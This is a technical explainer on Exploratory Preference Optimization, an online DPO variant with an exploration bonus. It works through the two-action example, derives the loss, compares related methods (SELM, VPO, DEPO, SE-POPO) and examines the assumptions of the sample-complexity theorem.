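# Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO): online DPO with an exploration bonus

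## Online DPO and the problem of responses it never tries

Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO) is a method for training language models from comparisons between pairs of responses. Tengyang Xie, Dylan Foster, Akshay Krishnamurthy, Corby Rosset, Ahmed Awadallah and Alexander Rakhlin, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Microsoft Research and MIT, proposed it in May 2024, and a revised version appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. XPO adds one term to the loss function of an existing method, online direct preference optimization (online DPO). The term is meant to make the model produce responses that the initial model would almost never produce.

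Online DPO already works well without an exploration bonus, so adding one needs justification. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-response example in which online DPO can run for a very long time without finding the better response.

### From comparisons to a loss

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a policy. Preference training starts from a reference policy, π_ref, usually a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning on example responses. A human or machine annotator then marks the better response in each pair of responses.

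Learning from these marks requires an assumption about how the annotator chooses. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which every response has a hidden reward r(x, y) and the annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one reward is higher by 1/2, that response has about a 62% chance. Because only the difference in rewards matters, adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

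The goal of training is high reward without straying too far from π_ref. The standard objective puts a price on straying:

J_β(π) = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

The average is over prompts and over responses drawn from π. The second part is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π_ref, so the objective is called KL-regularised. A small β penalises large departures only slightly. For example, raising one response from a probability of one in a thousand to near certainty adds a penalty of β·log 1000, or about 6.9β.

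Earlier methods first fitted a separate reward model to the comparisons and then ran reinforcement learning against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both steps. For any given reward, the policy that maximises J_β has a closed form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. It is a sum over all possible responses, so nobody can compute it in practice. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

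r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

and the awkward term depends on the prompt alone. In the difference between two rewards, which is all the Bradley-Terry model uses, it cancels. Putting that difference into the model and taking the negative log-likelihood of the annotator's choice gives the DPO loss for a pair in which y₊ won and y₋ lost:

−log σ( β log( π(y₊|x) / π_ref(y₊|x) ) − β log( π(y₋|x) / π_ref(y₋|x) ) )

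Minimising this loss raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. The policy also serves as its own reward model. The loss for each pair involves only the two responses in that pair, so what the policy learns depends on which responses are in the data.

### Where the pairs come from

Offline DPO uses pairs collected before training starts. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, objected that such pairs often come from a different model, and that even when they don't, the model being trained soon drifts away from the one that generated them. They proposed online DPO, in which the current policy generates two responses to a prompt at each step, a larger language model picks the better one, and the DPO loss on that pair updates the policy. Iterative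 DPO generates a large batch of pairs from the current policy, trains on the batch, and repeats this a few times. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, placed these variants on a single scale, the number of training steps between updates of the model that generates the responses, which runs from one step (fully online) to infinitely many (offline).

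Training on fresh pairs helps a lot. In Guo and colleagues' summarisation tests, human raters preferred the online model's output 64% of the time and the offline model's 8%, with the rest ties. Lanchantin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured its win rate on the instruction-following benchmark AlpacaEval, which was 83% with online DPO and 53% with offline DPO. When they updated the generator only every ten steps, the win rate was still 82%.

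All the online variants are limited because they sample new responses from the current policy, and nothing pushes the samples towards anything unusual. Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes it as relying solely on the randomness the policy already has. A response with a probability of one in a million turns up about once in a million samples, however good it is.

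### The two-action example

In Proposition 2.1 of their paper, Xie and colleagues prove that this worry is justified. Their example has a single prompt with two possible responses, a and b, whose rewards are r(a) = 1 and r(b) = 1/2. The reference policy almost always gives the worse response, b, since π_ref(a) = ε, where ε = exp(−1/(8β)). The policy class, meaning the set of policies that training can return, contains only π_ref and the policy that maximises J_β.

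Online DPO starts at π_ref and draws two responses. With probability (1 − ε)², which is at least 1 − 2ε, both are b, and the annotator has to compare b with b. The two log-ratios in the DPO loss are then identical, so the loss is −log σ(0) = log 2, about 0.69, for every policy. The version of online DPO considered here refits to all past pairs each round, so after t rounds of this kind the total loss is t·log 2 for both policies in the class. π_ref is therefore still a minimiser, and if the algorithm keeps it, the next round starts from the same policy.

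The chance that response a never appears in T rounds is at least (1 − 2ε)^T. At T = 1/(2ε) = ½·exp(1/(8β)), this bound is about 1/e, or 37%. The average wait for the first a is also roughly this many rounds.

| β | How often π_ref gives a | ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in 12 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 1 in 518 | 259 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 268,000 | 134,000 |
| 0.005 | 1 in 7.2 × 10^10 | 3.6 × 10^10 |

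Halving β squares the exponential, which is why the last column explodes.

The loss from being stuck is large throughout. π_ref scores barely more than 1/2 on J_β. A policy that always gives response a gets a reward of 1 and incurs a penalty of β·log(1/ε) = 1/8 for leaving the reference, so it scores 7/8. The true gap is therefore close to 3/8 when β is small. The proposition's bound is only 1/8, which is enough for its purpose. At β = 0.02, the optimal policy gives response b about once in 140 million samples.

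Sampling a for the first time may not end the delay. When a pair contains both a and b, the annotator picks a only 62% of the time. If the annotator picks b, the loss on that pair is 0.97 under the optimal policy and 0.69 under π_ref, so the algorithm stays at π_ref, which now has the lower loss. The proof doesn't account for this, and the typical delay is somewhat longer than the table shows.

Xie and colleagues note that the conclusion also holds for iterative and offline DPO. This makes sense because the chance of sampling the response a depends on how many pairs are drawn from π_ref in total, not on whether they are drawn in one large batch.

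### How much the example proves

The exponential in the table comes from the choice of ε. If a fixed reference policy produces response a 1% of the time, online DPO first sees a after about 50 rounds, regardless of β. The proposition instead uses a different reference policy for each β, because β determines how rare a response can be and still be worth learning. Moving onto a incurs a KL penalty of about β·log(1/ε) and gains 1/2 in reward, so the move is worthwhile as long as ε is larger than roughly exp(−1/(2β)). Lowering β lets rarer responses meet this condition but doesn't help passive sampling find them. The result matters when some responses are rare under the reference policy but good enough to justify the move. It has little relevance to a model that already gives its best responses now and then.

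The proposition requires β to be at most (1/8)·log 2, or about 0.087, and at that limit it guarantees a delay of only two rounds. Guo and colleagues trained with β = 0.1, as did Xie and colleagues in their own experiments, so the proposition, read literally, doesn't apply to the settings people use.

The literal reading is a bit unfair, however, because β only has meaning relative to the size of the rewards. Suppose response a beats response b by 5 units of reward instead of 1/2, so the annotator prefers it 99.3% of the time. The trade-off at β = 0.1 is then the same as the original trade-off at β = 0.01, and a reference policy that gives response a once in 268,000 draws again produces a wait of about 134,000 rounds. A correct proof could easily beat a wrong one by this much. So the small-β regime is less unusual than it looks from the value of β alone, at least for tasks where annotators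 nearly always agree.

The proposition's tie-breaking assumption is a weaker point. When all the data are b against b, the optimal policy fits them as well as π_ref does, and an algorithm that broke the tie in favour of the optimal policy would finish after one round. The proposition therefore shows only that online DPO can get stuck. XPO's extra term acts on precisely this tie. Still, ordinary training would make the unfavourable choice. The gradient of the DPO loss on a pair of identical responses is zero, because the upward and downward pushes on the response's probability cancel, so a network that starts at π_ref stays there.

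I find nothing comparable to say for having only two responses.

Real pairs nearly always contain two different responses, and training on their label changes the network's weights, which shifts the probabilities of responses that nobody has sampled yet. The example rules out this generalisation by design. Whether this generalisation tends to make rare good responses more or less likely is an empirical question.

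Something close to the b-against-b situation occurs in practice. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained on mathematics problems, they built each pair from one correct and one incorrect answer. They skipped any problem whose sampled answers were all correct or all incorrect, since it gave no pair, and this excluded roughly half of the samples in a batch. Many of the skipped problems were presumably just easy, but the model couldn't yet solve the all-incorrect ones, and it learned nothing from them directly. Training on other problems could still help with them later, a kind of generalisation that the two-action example leaves out.

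### Why sampling from the current policy is no cure

On-policy sampling, meaning training on the current policy's own responses, does not solve this problem, despite the gains of online over offline DPO. It removes the mismatch between the policy that generated the data and the policy being trained. The two-action example has no such mismatch, since every response comes from the current policy, but that policy hardly ever produces a. Xie and colleagues make this distinction and add that drawing both responses from the current policy can fail at small β even when π_ref covers the good responses well. XPO therefore draws one response of each pair from π_ref.

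The gap from the optimum in the proposition lasts for a limited number of rounds, and there are now proofs that training without any exploration bonus converges. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) overstates the proposition by citing it for a constant gap and concluding that some kind of exploration is necessary.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies an algorithm that draws one response from the policy that looks best on the data so far and the other from π_ref. Its regret, the total shortfall from the optimum over T rounds, grows only as log T. With rewards between 0 and 1, the KL penalty ensures that the optimal policy never gives a response more than exp(1/β) times its probability under π_ref, so any response the optimal policy favors will eventually appear in the reference's samples. But the regret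 bound contains the same factor, which is about 5 × 10^21 at β = 0.02. This fits Proposition 2.1 rather well, since passive exploration eventually succeeds for a fixed β, but the guarantee becomes useless as β shrinks. The paper also reports simulations with six actions, in which the greedy method did nearly as well as methods with an exploration bonus, but the simulations used the equivalent of β = 1, far above the small values in dispute.

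Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, goes further and covers online DPO with both responses drawn from the current policy. The analysis measures regret only on the response that the learned reward ranks highest, rather than scoring the whole policy on J_β, and shows that total regret stays below a fixed bound however long training runs. This is a serious counterargument, since many applications need only the top response. However, the result requires β to stay fixed and every reward function in the fitted class to have a single best response that beats the alternatives by some minimum margin. The reward that corresponds to π_ref is flat, with a and b exactly tied, so this condition excludes the class that Xie and colleagues use. The proof also relies on a bound on how far the policy's probabilities can differ from the reference's. That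 bound is again exponential in 1/β, so even a finite total can mean far more comparisons than is practical to collect.

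## The XPO loss and why lowering a probability is optimistic

The term that XPO adds to the DPO loss lowers the probability of responses drawn from π_ref. This seems an odd way to explore, since the term contains no measure of novelty or uncertainty.

### One round of the algorithm

Xie and colleagues start from the reference policy and an empty set of comparisons. Each round of their Algorithm 1 has three steps:

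1. Draw a prompt x, a response y from the current policy and a response ỹ from π_ref.
2. Ask the annotator which response is better, and add the labelled pair to the pairs from all earlier rounds.
3. Take as the next policy the one in the policy class that minimises

α · Σ log π(ỹ|x) − Σ log σ( β log( π(y₊|x) / π_ref(y₊|x) ) − β log( π(y₋|x) / π_ref(y₋|x) ) )

Both sums run over all rounds so far. The part with σ is the DPO loss, and α · Σ log π(ỹ|x) is the exploration bonus. When α = 0, only the DPO loss remains, and the algorithm differs from online DPO only in the source of ỹ. After T rounds, the algorithm returns whichever of its policies has the highest J_β, as estimated on validation data.

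The bonus is part of a loss, so minimising it makes log π(ỹ|x) more negative, even though "bonus" sounds like something to maximise. It does this whether ỹ won or lost its comparison. If ỹ lost, the DPO loss also lowers its probability, but if ỹ won, the DPO loss raises it and so opposes the bonus.

The probability that ỹ loses goes to other responses, and the bonus doesn't determine which. Suppose a policy halves the probability of every response that the annotator has compared on some prompt, and spreads the freed probability over responses that nobody has compared. Both log-ratios in each pair fall by log 2, so their difference and the DPO loss stay the same, but the bonus falls by α·log 2 for every ỹ. With a completely flexible policy class, repeated halving would lower the total loss without limit, and the minimisation would have no solution. Xie and colleagues rule this out by assuming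 a fixed bound on the size of any policy's log-ratio to π_ref.

### From a low probability to a high value

Optimism means acting on the most favourable view of the world that fits the data so far. Doing so earns a high reward if the view is right and produces data that correct it if it is wrong. Xie and colleagues use an argument they call implicit Q*-approximation to show that a lower log π(ỹ|x) corresponds to a more favourable view.

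A language model writes a response one token at a time. Call the prompt plus the tokens so far the state s, and the next token a. Let f(s, a) be an estimate of the reward still to come, net of later KL penalties, if the model picks a now and chooses optimally afterwards. The true value of this quantity is Q*. From f follow a value for each state and a policy:

V(s) = β log Σₐ π_ref(a|s) · exp( f(s, a)/β )

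π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp( (f(s, a) − V(s))/β )

The policy is the closed-form solution from the derivation of DPO, applied to a single token. If f is consistent, a token's score f(s, a) equals its reward r(s, a) plus the value V(s′) of the state it leads to. The Bellman error is the difference, f(s, a) − r(s, a) − V(s′), which is zero everywhere for Q*.

Taking the logarithm of the policy gives, for each token,

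β log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s) + Bellman error

When these are added up over a whole response, every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus. What remains is

β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = r(x, y) − V(x) + summed Bellman errors

For the optimal policy, the errors are zero, which gives the identity behind DPO, with V(x) equal to β log Z(x). The cancellation works on each individual response because appending a token leads to exactly one next state. It would fail with random transitions, so Xie and colleagues restrict their results to deterministic ones.

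Solving for V(x) at the response ỹ, and neglecting the Bellman errors, gives

V(x) ≈ r(x, ỹ) − β log( π(ỹ|x) / π_ref(ỹ|x) )

Neither r(x, ỹ) nor π_ref(ỹ|x) depends on the policy being trained, so lowering log π(ỹ|x) by one raises the estimated value of the prompt by β. A policy that rarely gives the reference model's usual answer therefore implies that a much better answer exists. Among policies that fit the comparisons about equally well, the bonus favours the one with the highest implied value.

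Neglecting the Bellman errors matters, though, because a policy that has moved from ordinary answers to gibberish also has a low log π(ỹ|x) and gets the same bonus as one that has moved to brilliant answers. *Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the average of log π(ỹ|x) − log π_ref(ỹ|x) over reference responses is minus a KL divergence. This average is zero at π_ref and negative for every other policy, which is why plain DPO also makes reference responses less likely. The bonus favours any move away from π_ref, and the algorithm has to learn from the comparisons whether the move was good.

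### The two-action example again

In the example behind Proposition 2.1 with β = 0.02, XPO chooses between the optimal policy and π_ref, which gives the better response, a, with probability 1/518. XPO's first policy is π_ref, so both responses in the first pair are b with probability 99.6%.

| | π_ref | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO loss on a pair of two b's | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| log π(b) | −0.002 | −18.75 |
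| Implied value of the prompt | 0.5 | 0.875 |

The total loss is 0.69 − 0.002α for π_ref and 0.69 − 18.75α for the optimal policy. The optimal policy's loss is lower for any α above zero, so XPO switches to it after one round, long before online DPO would typically have sampled *a*.

The policy XPO selects here also implies the correct reward gap between a and b. The optimal policy's log-ratios, multiplied by β, are 0.125 for a and −0.375 for b, a difference of exactly 0.5.

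This is an easy test of optimism, since the only alternative to π_ref is the better policy. Suppose instead that a and b are equally good, so that π_ref is the better policy. XPO still switches after the first round, because the data so far are the same. From then on it compares a with b, and each comparison adds an average of 0.031 less to the DPO loss of π_ref than to that of the wrong policy. But the exploration bonus also favours the wrong policy by 18.75α per round, so XPO switches back to π_ref only if α is below about 0.0017. With a larger α, it keeps sampling from the wrong policy indefinitely, although the final validation step could still return π_ref.

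A small α causes a milder problem. In the original example, b may win the first comparison with a, which adds 0.28 more to the optimal policy's loss than to π_ref's. At α = 0.001, XPO then returns to π_ref, but the bonus keeps accumulating and brings it back to the optimal policy by about round 15. So "any α above zero" holds for the first round, but after that the size of α matters. In the theorem of Xie and colleagues, α shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

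All this assumes that step 3 finds the exact minimum. In a model with one adjustable score per response, the gradient of log π(b) is proportional to π(a), which starts at 1/518. Plain gradient descent from π_ref would therefore need a number of steps that grows like 1/π_ref(a), which is again exponential in 1/β. XPO would then need exponentially many gradient steps instead of exponentially many labelled comparisons, which is still an improvement when labels are the expensive part. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus makes the loss non-convex, and expect the minimisation to get harder as β shrinks.

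### Why one response comes from π_ref

If both responses came from the current policy, XPO would fail badly in the version of the example with equal rewards. It would switch to the policy that nearly always gives a, and from then on nearly every pair would compare a with a. Like pairs of two b's, these pairs can't be used to distinguish the policies, so the comparisons would hardly ever test the optimistic guess. Xie and colleagues warn of this general kind of failure. Drawing ỹ from π_ref ensures that each new response is compared with an ordinary one.

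Their regret decomposition, which is exact, makes the reason clearer. Write e(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y) for the error in a policy's implied reward, and π* for the optimal policy. For any fixed distribution ν over responses, the shortfall of π is

J_β(π*) − J_β(π) = β · E_ν[ log π(y|x) − log π*(y|x) ] + E_π[ e(x, y) ] − E_ν[ e(x, y) ]

The bonus lowers the part with the logarithms. The remaining part is the difference between the policy's error on its own responses and its error on responses from ν, and a pair with one response from each source provides evidence about that difference. XPO takes ν = π_ref, so it can use the same ỹ for both the bonus and the preference pair. In the two-action example, the shortfall of π_ref is 0.374, all of it from the logarithmic part. The difference in errors is zero, so DPO alone has nothing to correct.

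Algorithm 2 lets the user choose ν, the source of ỹ, each round based on the policies so far. If ν changes, the bonus may need a fresh batch of responses every round, whereas responses from a fixed source can be reused. Algorithm 3 draws ỹ from a randomly chosen past or current policy and applies the bonus to responses those policies have already generated. The bonus therefore pushes the model away from the responses it has been producing during training, not only from those typical of the initial model.

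### The bonuses of SELM and VPO

Two other groups posted very similar bonuses just before XPO appeared. Zhang and colleagues derived the bonus in their method, SELM, from a reward model. They first added α times the highest reward that the model assigns to any response, so that fitting favours reward models that give some response a high reward. They then replaced this maximum with the best achievable reward relative to a π_ref response, minus the KL penalty. Solving for the best policy and substituting DPO's formula for the reward gives the DPO loss plus αβ times the average of log π over π_ref responses, which is XPO's loss apart from the scaling of α.

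The two methods differ more in practice. SELM replaces π_ref with the newly trained model after each iteration, while XPO keeps π_ref fixed. SELM's bonus therefore pushes the model away from its own recent responses, and its KL penalty no longer ties the model to the original one. SELM also ranks each new response against two existing responses from a dataset and trains on the best and worst of the three.

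Cen, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO), started from max J, the best regularised score that any policy could reach if the fitted reward were true. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt raises max J without changing the fit to the comparisons, so they required the average reward under some fixed calibration distribution to be zero. Then max J equals −β times the average of log π − log π_ref over the calibration distribution. Choosing π_ref as the calibration distribution gives XPO's bonus again. For offline training, VPO uses the same term with the opposite sign, because no new comparisons will arrive to correct an optimistic mistake.

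In their online experiments with language models, however, Cen and colleagues applied the bonus to rejected responses. This avoids lowering the probability of preferred responses, but the distribution of rejected responses changes with the policy, while the derivation requires a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the algorithm. VPO's basic online algorithm also draws both responses from the current policy, which Xie and colleagues warn against.

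### An objection to exploration bonuses

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* proves that a bonus of max J has no effect under the usual KL penalty. For a reward r, max J equals β log E[exp(r/β)], where the average is over π_ref. Substituting DPO's reward, β log(π/π_ref), turns this into β times the logarithm of the summed probabilities of all responses. These probabilities sum to one, so the bonus is zero for every policy and doesn't change which policies are optimal.

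The result depends on how the substitution fixes the free constant. In the two-action example, DPO's formula gives the optimal policy rewards of 0.125 and −0.375 and gives π_ref a reward of zero for both actions. Max J is zero in both cases, so the tie remains. If the constant is instead chosen so that the average reward under π_ref is zero, the optimal policy's rewards become 0.499 and −0.001. This breaks the tie, because max J is now 0.374 for the optimal policy and zero for π_ref. The proof therefore shows that max J needs calibration, as Cen and colleagues had said.

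The objection doesn't apply to XPO's derivation. The value estimate there contains r(x, ỹ), the true reward of an actual response, which is the same for every candidate policy and so fixes the constant. The regret decomposition also doesn't use max J as a bonus. The paper largely accepts this. Its main text attributes the max J formulation to SELM and VPO, although an appendix groups XPO with them. The attribution to SELM and VPO is itself doubtful, since both methods had altered the formula before deriving their losses. The paper's specific criticism of XPO is that the derivation relies on the logarithm in the KL divergence and doesn't carry over to other penalties, which isn't a problem for anyone who uses the KL penalty.

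The paper even classifies XPO's actual bonus as a valid case of its framework. Under that framework, a bonus is optimistic if its upward pull on a response's probability weakens the more often past sampling has produced that response. XPO's bonus meets this condition because it pushes π(y|x) down with a strength of π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x), which is larger for responses that are common under π_ref.

But the test is meant to use all the policies that have generated data so far, and the paper substitutes π_ref for them, which is a poor substitute after many rounds. The bonus would treat a response that is very rare under π_ref as unexplored, even if XPO had already tried it a hundred times.

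### A bonus that depends on past comparisons

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make the related complaint that earlier bonuses don't track which responses the comparisons already cover, so a policy can abandon a promising kind of response on little evidence. This main complaint applies to Algorithm 1, and less so to Algorithm 3. They also say that those bonuses are hard to estimate because they are averages over the current policy's responses, but XPO's average is over π_ref.

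Their method, DEPO, represents each response by the average of a frozen model's internal activations, compressed to 512 numbers. A pair is then the difference ψ between two such vectors. DEPO collects all past pairs in a matrix M = λI + Σψψᵀ and gives each pair an uncertainty radius

b = γ · √( ψᵀ M⁻¹ ψ )

The radius shrinks in directions that past comparisons cover. With λ = 1 and the same ψ of length one in every comparison, the square root is 0.71 after one comparison and 0.10 after 99. The theoretical bonus adds this radius to the estimated reward gap between a new response and a comparison response, then applies σ to get an upper estimate of the new response's chance of winning.

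To avoid extra sampling, the practical loss keeps only the comparison response's log-ratio inside σ, together with the radius. In the theoretical bonus that log-ratio has a minus sign, so maximising the bonus lowers the response's probability, as in XPO. The printed practical loss has a plus sign instead, which would raise the probability, but this is probably a misprint.

The small size of the radius is a bigger problem. The activations come from a frozen model, so b doesn't depend on the policy being trained and can affect training only by shifting the point at which σ is evaluated. DEPO sets γ so that the median pair has a radius of about 0.02 at the default setting. A shift of 0.02 changes the slope of σ by at most about 2%, and a pair ten times as uncertain as the median changes it by only about a fifth. With the radius at zero, DEPO's theoretical bonus is identical to that of POPO,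 a 2025 exploration method that doesn't track past comparisons. Any advantage of DEPO over XPO may therefore have little to do with the data-dependent part.

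## What the sample-complexity theorem proves and assumes

In the two-action example, XPO switches to the better policy after one round. Theorem 3.1 of Xie and colleagues is the general guarantee. It bounds the shortfall of the policy π̂ that XPO returns after T rounds, with one labelled comparison per round. With probability at least 1 − δ,

J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) ≤ const · (V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) · √( C_cov · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T )

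π* is again the optimal policy, |Π| is the number of policies in the class Π, and "const" is a fixed number that doesn't depend on the problem. All rewards lie between 0 and R_max. V_max limits how far the policies can move from π_ref, in that log(π/π_ref) lies between −V_max/β and V_max/β for every policy in the class and every response. C_cov is the coverability of the class.

Up to logarithmic factors, XPO needs about (V_max + R_max)² · e^(4R_max) · C_cov · log|Π| / Δ² comparisons to get the shortfall below Δ, so halving Δ quadruples the number. The formula has no explicit exp(1/β) factor, whereas online DPO can need a number of rounds exponential in 1/β (Proposition 2.1).

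### Coverability

Coverability measures how well one distribution μ over responses could cover every policy in the class at once. For a single prompt,

C_cov = min over μ of the largest value of π(y)/μ(y), over all responses y and all policies π in Π

The algorithm never samples from μ and doesn't need it as an input. The best μ gives each response a probability proportional to the highest probability that any policy gives it, so C_cov is the sum of those highest probabilities. With several prompts, C_cov is the average of these sums.

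In the two-action example with β = 0.02, the optimal policy almost always chooses action a, while π_ref chooses action b 99.8% of the time. The best μ is close to a coin flip, so C_cov is just under 2. Older guarantees for passive exploration use π_ref in place of μ, which makes the largest ratio about 1/ε, or 518. At β = 0.01, that ratio rises to 268,000, while C_cov stays below 2.

The gain is smaller when there are many unusual responses. Suppose π_ref nearly always gives one familiar response, N unusual responses equally share a total probability of ε, and for each response the class contains a policy that always gives it. The ratio to π_ref is then about N/ε, and C_cov is about N + 1. The number of comparisons the theorem requires therefore no longer grows as the unusual responses become rarer under π_ref, but it still grows with N. For language models N could be enormous. A vocabulary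 of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 responses of 100 tokens. Xie and colleagues point out that C_cov can be far smaller than the number of responses if the policies in the class are highly correlated, but they don't estimate it for a language model.

C_cov is finite under the theorem's other assumptions, because the limit on log-ratios keeps it below exp(V_max/β). If C_cov is close to exp(V_max/β), the sample-complexity bound is again exponential in 1/β.

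The theorem is also a loose guide to how many comparisons XPO needs in practice. In the two-action example, V_max is 0.375 and R_max is 1. XPO solves this example in one round, but with const set to one and δ = 0.05, the bound falls below π_ref's own shortfall of 0.374 only after about 7 million comparisons. By this count, the theorem proves an advantage over online DPO only when β is below about 0.0076.

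### How the proof works

XPO returns the best of its policies, so its shortfall is at most the average shortfall over all rounds. The regret decomposition splits each round's shortfall into an optimism part (the logarithms) and a difference in reward errors. The theorem assumes the final selection is exact and doesn't count the labels needed for validation. This matters little, since a policy picked at random from the rounds satisfies the same bound on average.

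The optimism part is where the XPO loss comes in. Each round's policy minimises that loss over a class that contains π*, so its loss can't be higher than that of π*. After allowing for sampling noise, this gives for round t

α · E_ref[ log π − log π* ] + κ · E_past[ (error in reward gap)² ] ≤ noise

E_past averages over the kinds of pairs that earlier rounds produced, and κ = 1/(8(R_max + V_max)e^(2R_max))². The noise shrinks as t grows. A policy that is more optimistic than π* makes the first term negative, which allows larger errors on past pairs. But the negative term also lowers the shortfall in the decomposition, so the two effects can offset each other.

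This inequality bounds errors on past pairs, but the shortfall depends on errors on the current policy's responses. Coverability connects the two. A response y counts as unfamiliar until the probabilities that past policies gave it add up to C_cov · μ(y). No single policy gives y more than C_cov · μ(y), so the total probability y receives while unfamiliar is at most 2C_cov · μ(y). Summed over all responses, this limit is 2C_cov however long training runs, or about four rounds' worth of probability in the two-action example. Once a response is familiar, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds the current error by the past squared errors, with a coverage term that totals order C_cov · log T over training.

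This argument requires the comparison response ỹ to come from a fixed source. Xie and colleagues say that guarantees also exist for some changing sources, including the past policies used in Algorithm 3. But for these, their appendix gives a bound only in terms of a more abstract measure of how much errors can grow from past to current policies, and it doesn't show that coverability controls that measure.

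What remains is to choose α. Apart from logarithms, the bound is now the sum of α · C_cov/(βκ) and β · log|Π|/(αT). A larger α increases the first term and decreases the second, and the best choice makes them equal:

α = const · β / ((V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max)) · √( log(|Π|T/δ) / (T · C_cov) )

For the two-action example with β = 0.02, T = 1,000 and const set to one, α is about 0.00014. This is well below 0.0017, above which XPO never recovered from a wrong guess in the version with equal rewards.

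Nobody can calculate this α for a language model, because the range of the hidden rewards is unknown and calculating C_cov would require knowing the highest probability that any policy in the class gives to each response. A network's real-valued weights can also be set in infinitely many ways, so log|Π| has to be replaced with another measure, which Xie and colleagues say standard arguments provide. The formula suggests that α should shrink with more rounds, but it doesn't give a usable starting value.

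### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the policy class Π contains π*, the optimal policy for the true reward and the chosen β. For a language model, this means that some setting of the weights reproduces π* exactly. Xie and colleagues call this assumption minimal, and it is standard in this kind of theory. A larger network makes it more plausible but can raise both log|Π| and C_cov. The theorem also assumes that the comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model.

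The limit on log-ratios is stricter than it looks, because a response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens. With β = 0.1 and V_max = 5, the sum can't exceed 50. A policy that made every token of just one 500-token response about 10% likelier than π_ref does would reach this limit. Xie and colleagues say that V_max is measurable and controllable in practice, and that the error bound grows only in proportion to it. But the limit applies to every response, including ones nobody has sampled, so measurements can reveal violations but can't rule them out.

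The theorem assumes deterministic transitions. Ordinary text generation satisfies this assumption, but an agent whose tools return unpredictable results does not. Xie and colleagues don't think the DPO loss suits that case without changes.

Finally, the theorem assumes that each round finds the exact minimum of the loss. This is hard even in a simple model where each response has a score s(y) that is linear in the parameters, and π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(s(y)/β). The DPO loss is then convex, so gradient descent can find its minimum. But the exploration bonus contains log π(ỹ), which includes subtracting the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. This makes the bonus concave, so the total loss can have several separate minima.

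Xie and colleagues note that the loss becomes convex again when β is above roughly R_max. As β goes to zero, with a suitable α, the loss approaches the standard objective for global optimism, which is intractable in general. The theorem bounds the number of comparisons but not the computing time, and XPO's advantage over online DPO appears at small β, where Xie and colleagues expect the loss to be hardest to minimise.

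### The cost of a wide reward range

The factor e^(2R_max) is harmless when annotators are often unsure, but it grows very quickly once they nearly always agree.

| R_max | Best response beats worst | Factor in the error | Factor in the number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.4 | 55 |
| 2 | 88% | 55 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 22,000 | 4.9 × 10^8 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 4.9 × 10^8 | 2.4 × 10^17 |

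This happens because σ flattens out. A response that is 5 units better than its opponent wins 99.3% of the time, and one that is 6 units better wins 99.75%. An annotator who compares both with the same weak response will hardly ever reveal which is better. In a direct comparison between the two, the better one wins 73% of the time.

This undermines one argument for the theorem's practical relevance. At β = 0.1, the setting people use, online DPO had to wait 134,000 rounds only with a reward gap of 5 units, and at that gap the reward-range factor in XPO's bound is 490 million. So the theorem doesn't prove that XPO is faster in that case.

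Part of the exponential factor comes from a loose step in the proof. To turn errors in win probability into errors in reward, the appendix uses an inequality that introduces a factor of e^(2R_max). But if the true reward gap is at most R_max and the estimate is off by d, the two win probabilities differ by at least ¼ · e^(−R_max) · (1 − e^(−d)). Using this bound instead would reduce the factor to about e^(R_max). At R_max = 5, the factors would be about 150 in the error and 22,000 in the number of comparisons. This is a big improvement, but the dependence on R_max would still be exponential.

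*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the exponential dependence can be avoided under the Bradley-Terry model. Xie and colleagues had called it "intrinsic" to that model and noted that all guarantees before theirs also had it. Chen, Chen and colleagues' method, SE-POPO, changes both the bonus and the source of the second response.

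The new bonus is the policy's estimated chance of beating a response y′ from a fixed sampler. The practical version maximises the average of σ(−β log(π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x))). Maximising this bonus, like maximising XPO's, lowers the probability of comparison responses, but σ keeps the new bonus below 1. Comparisons measure win probabilities directly, so the inner routine, POPO, can guarantee a near-optimal win rate without a factor of R_max.

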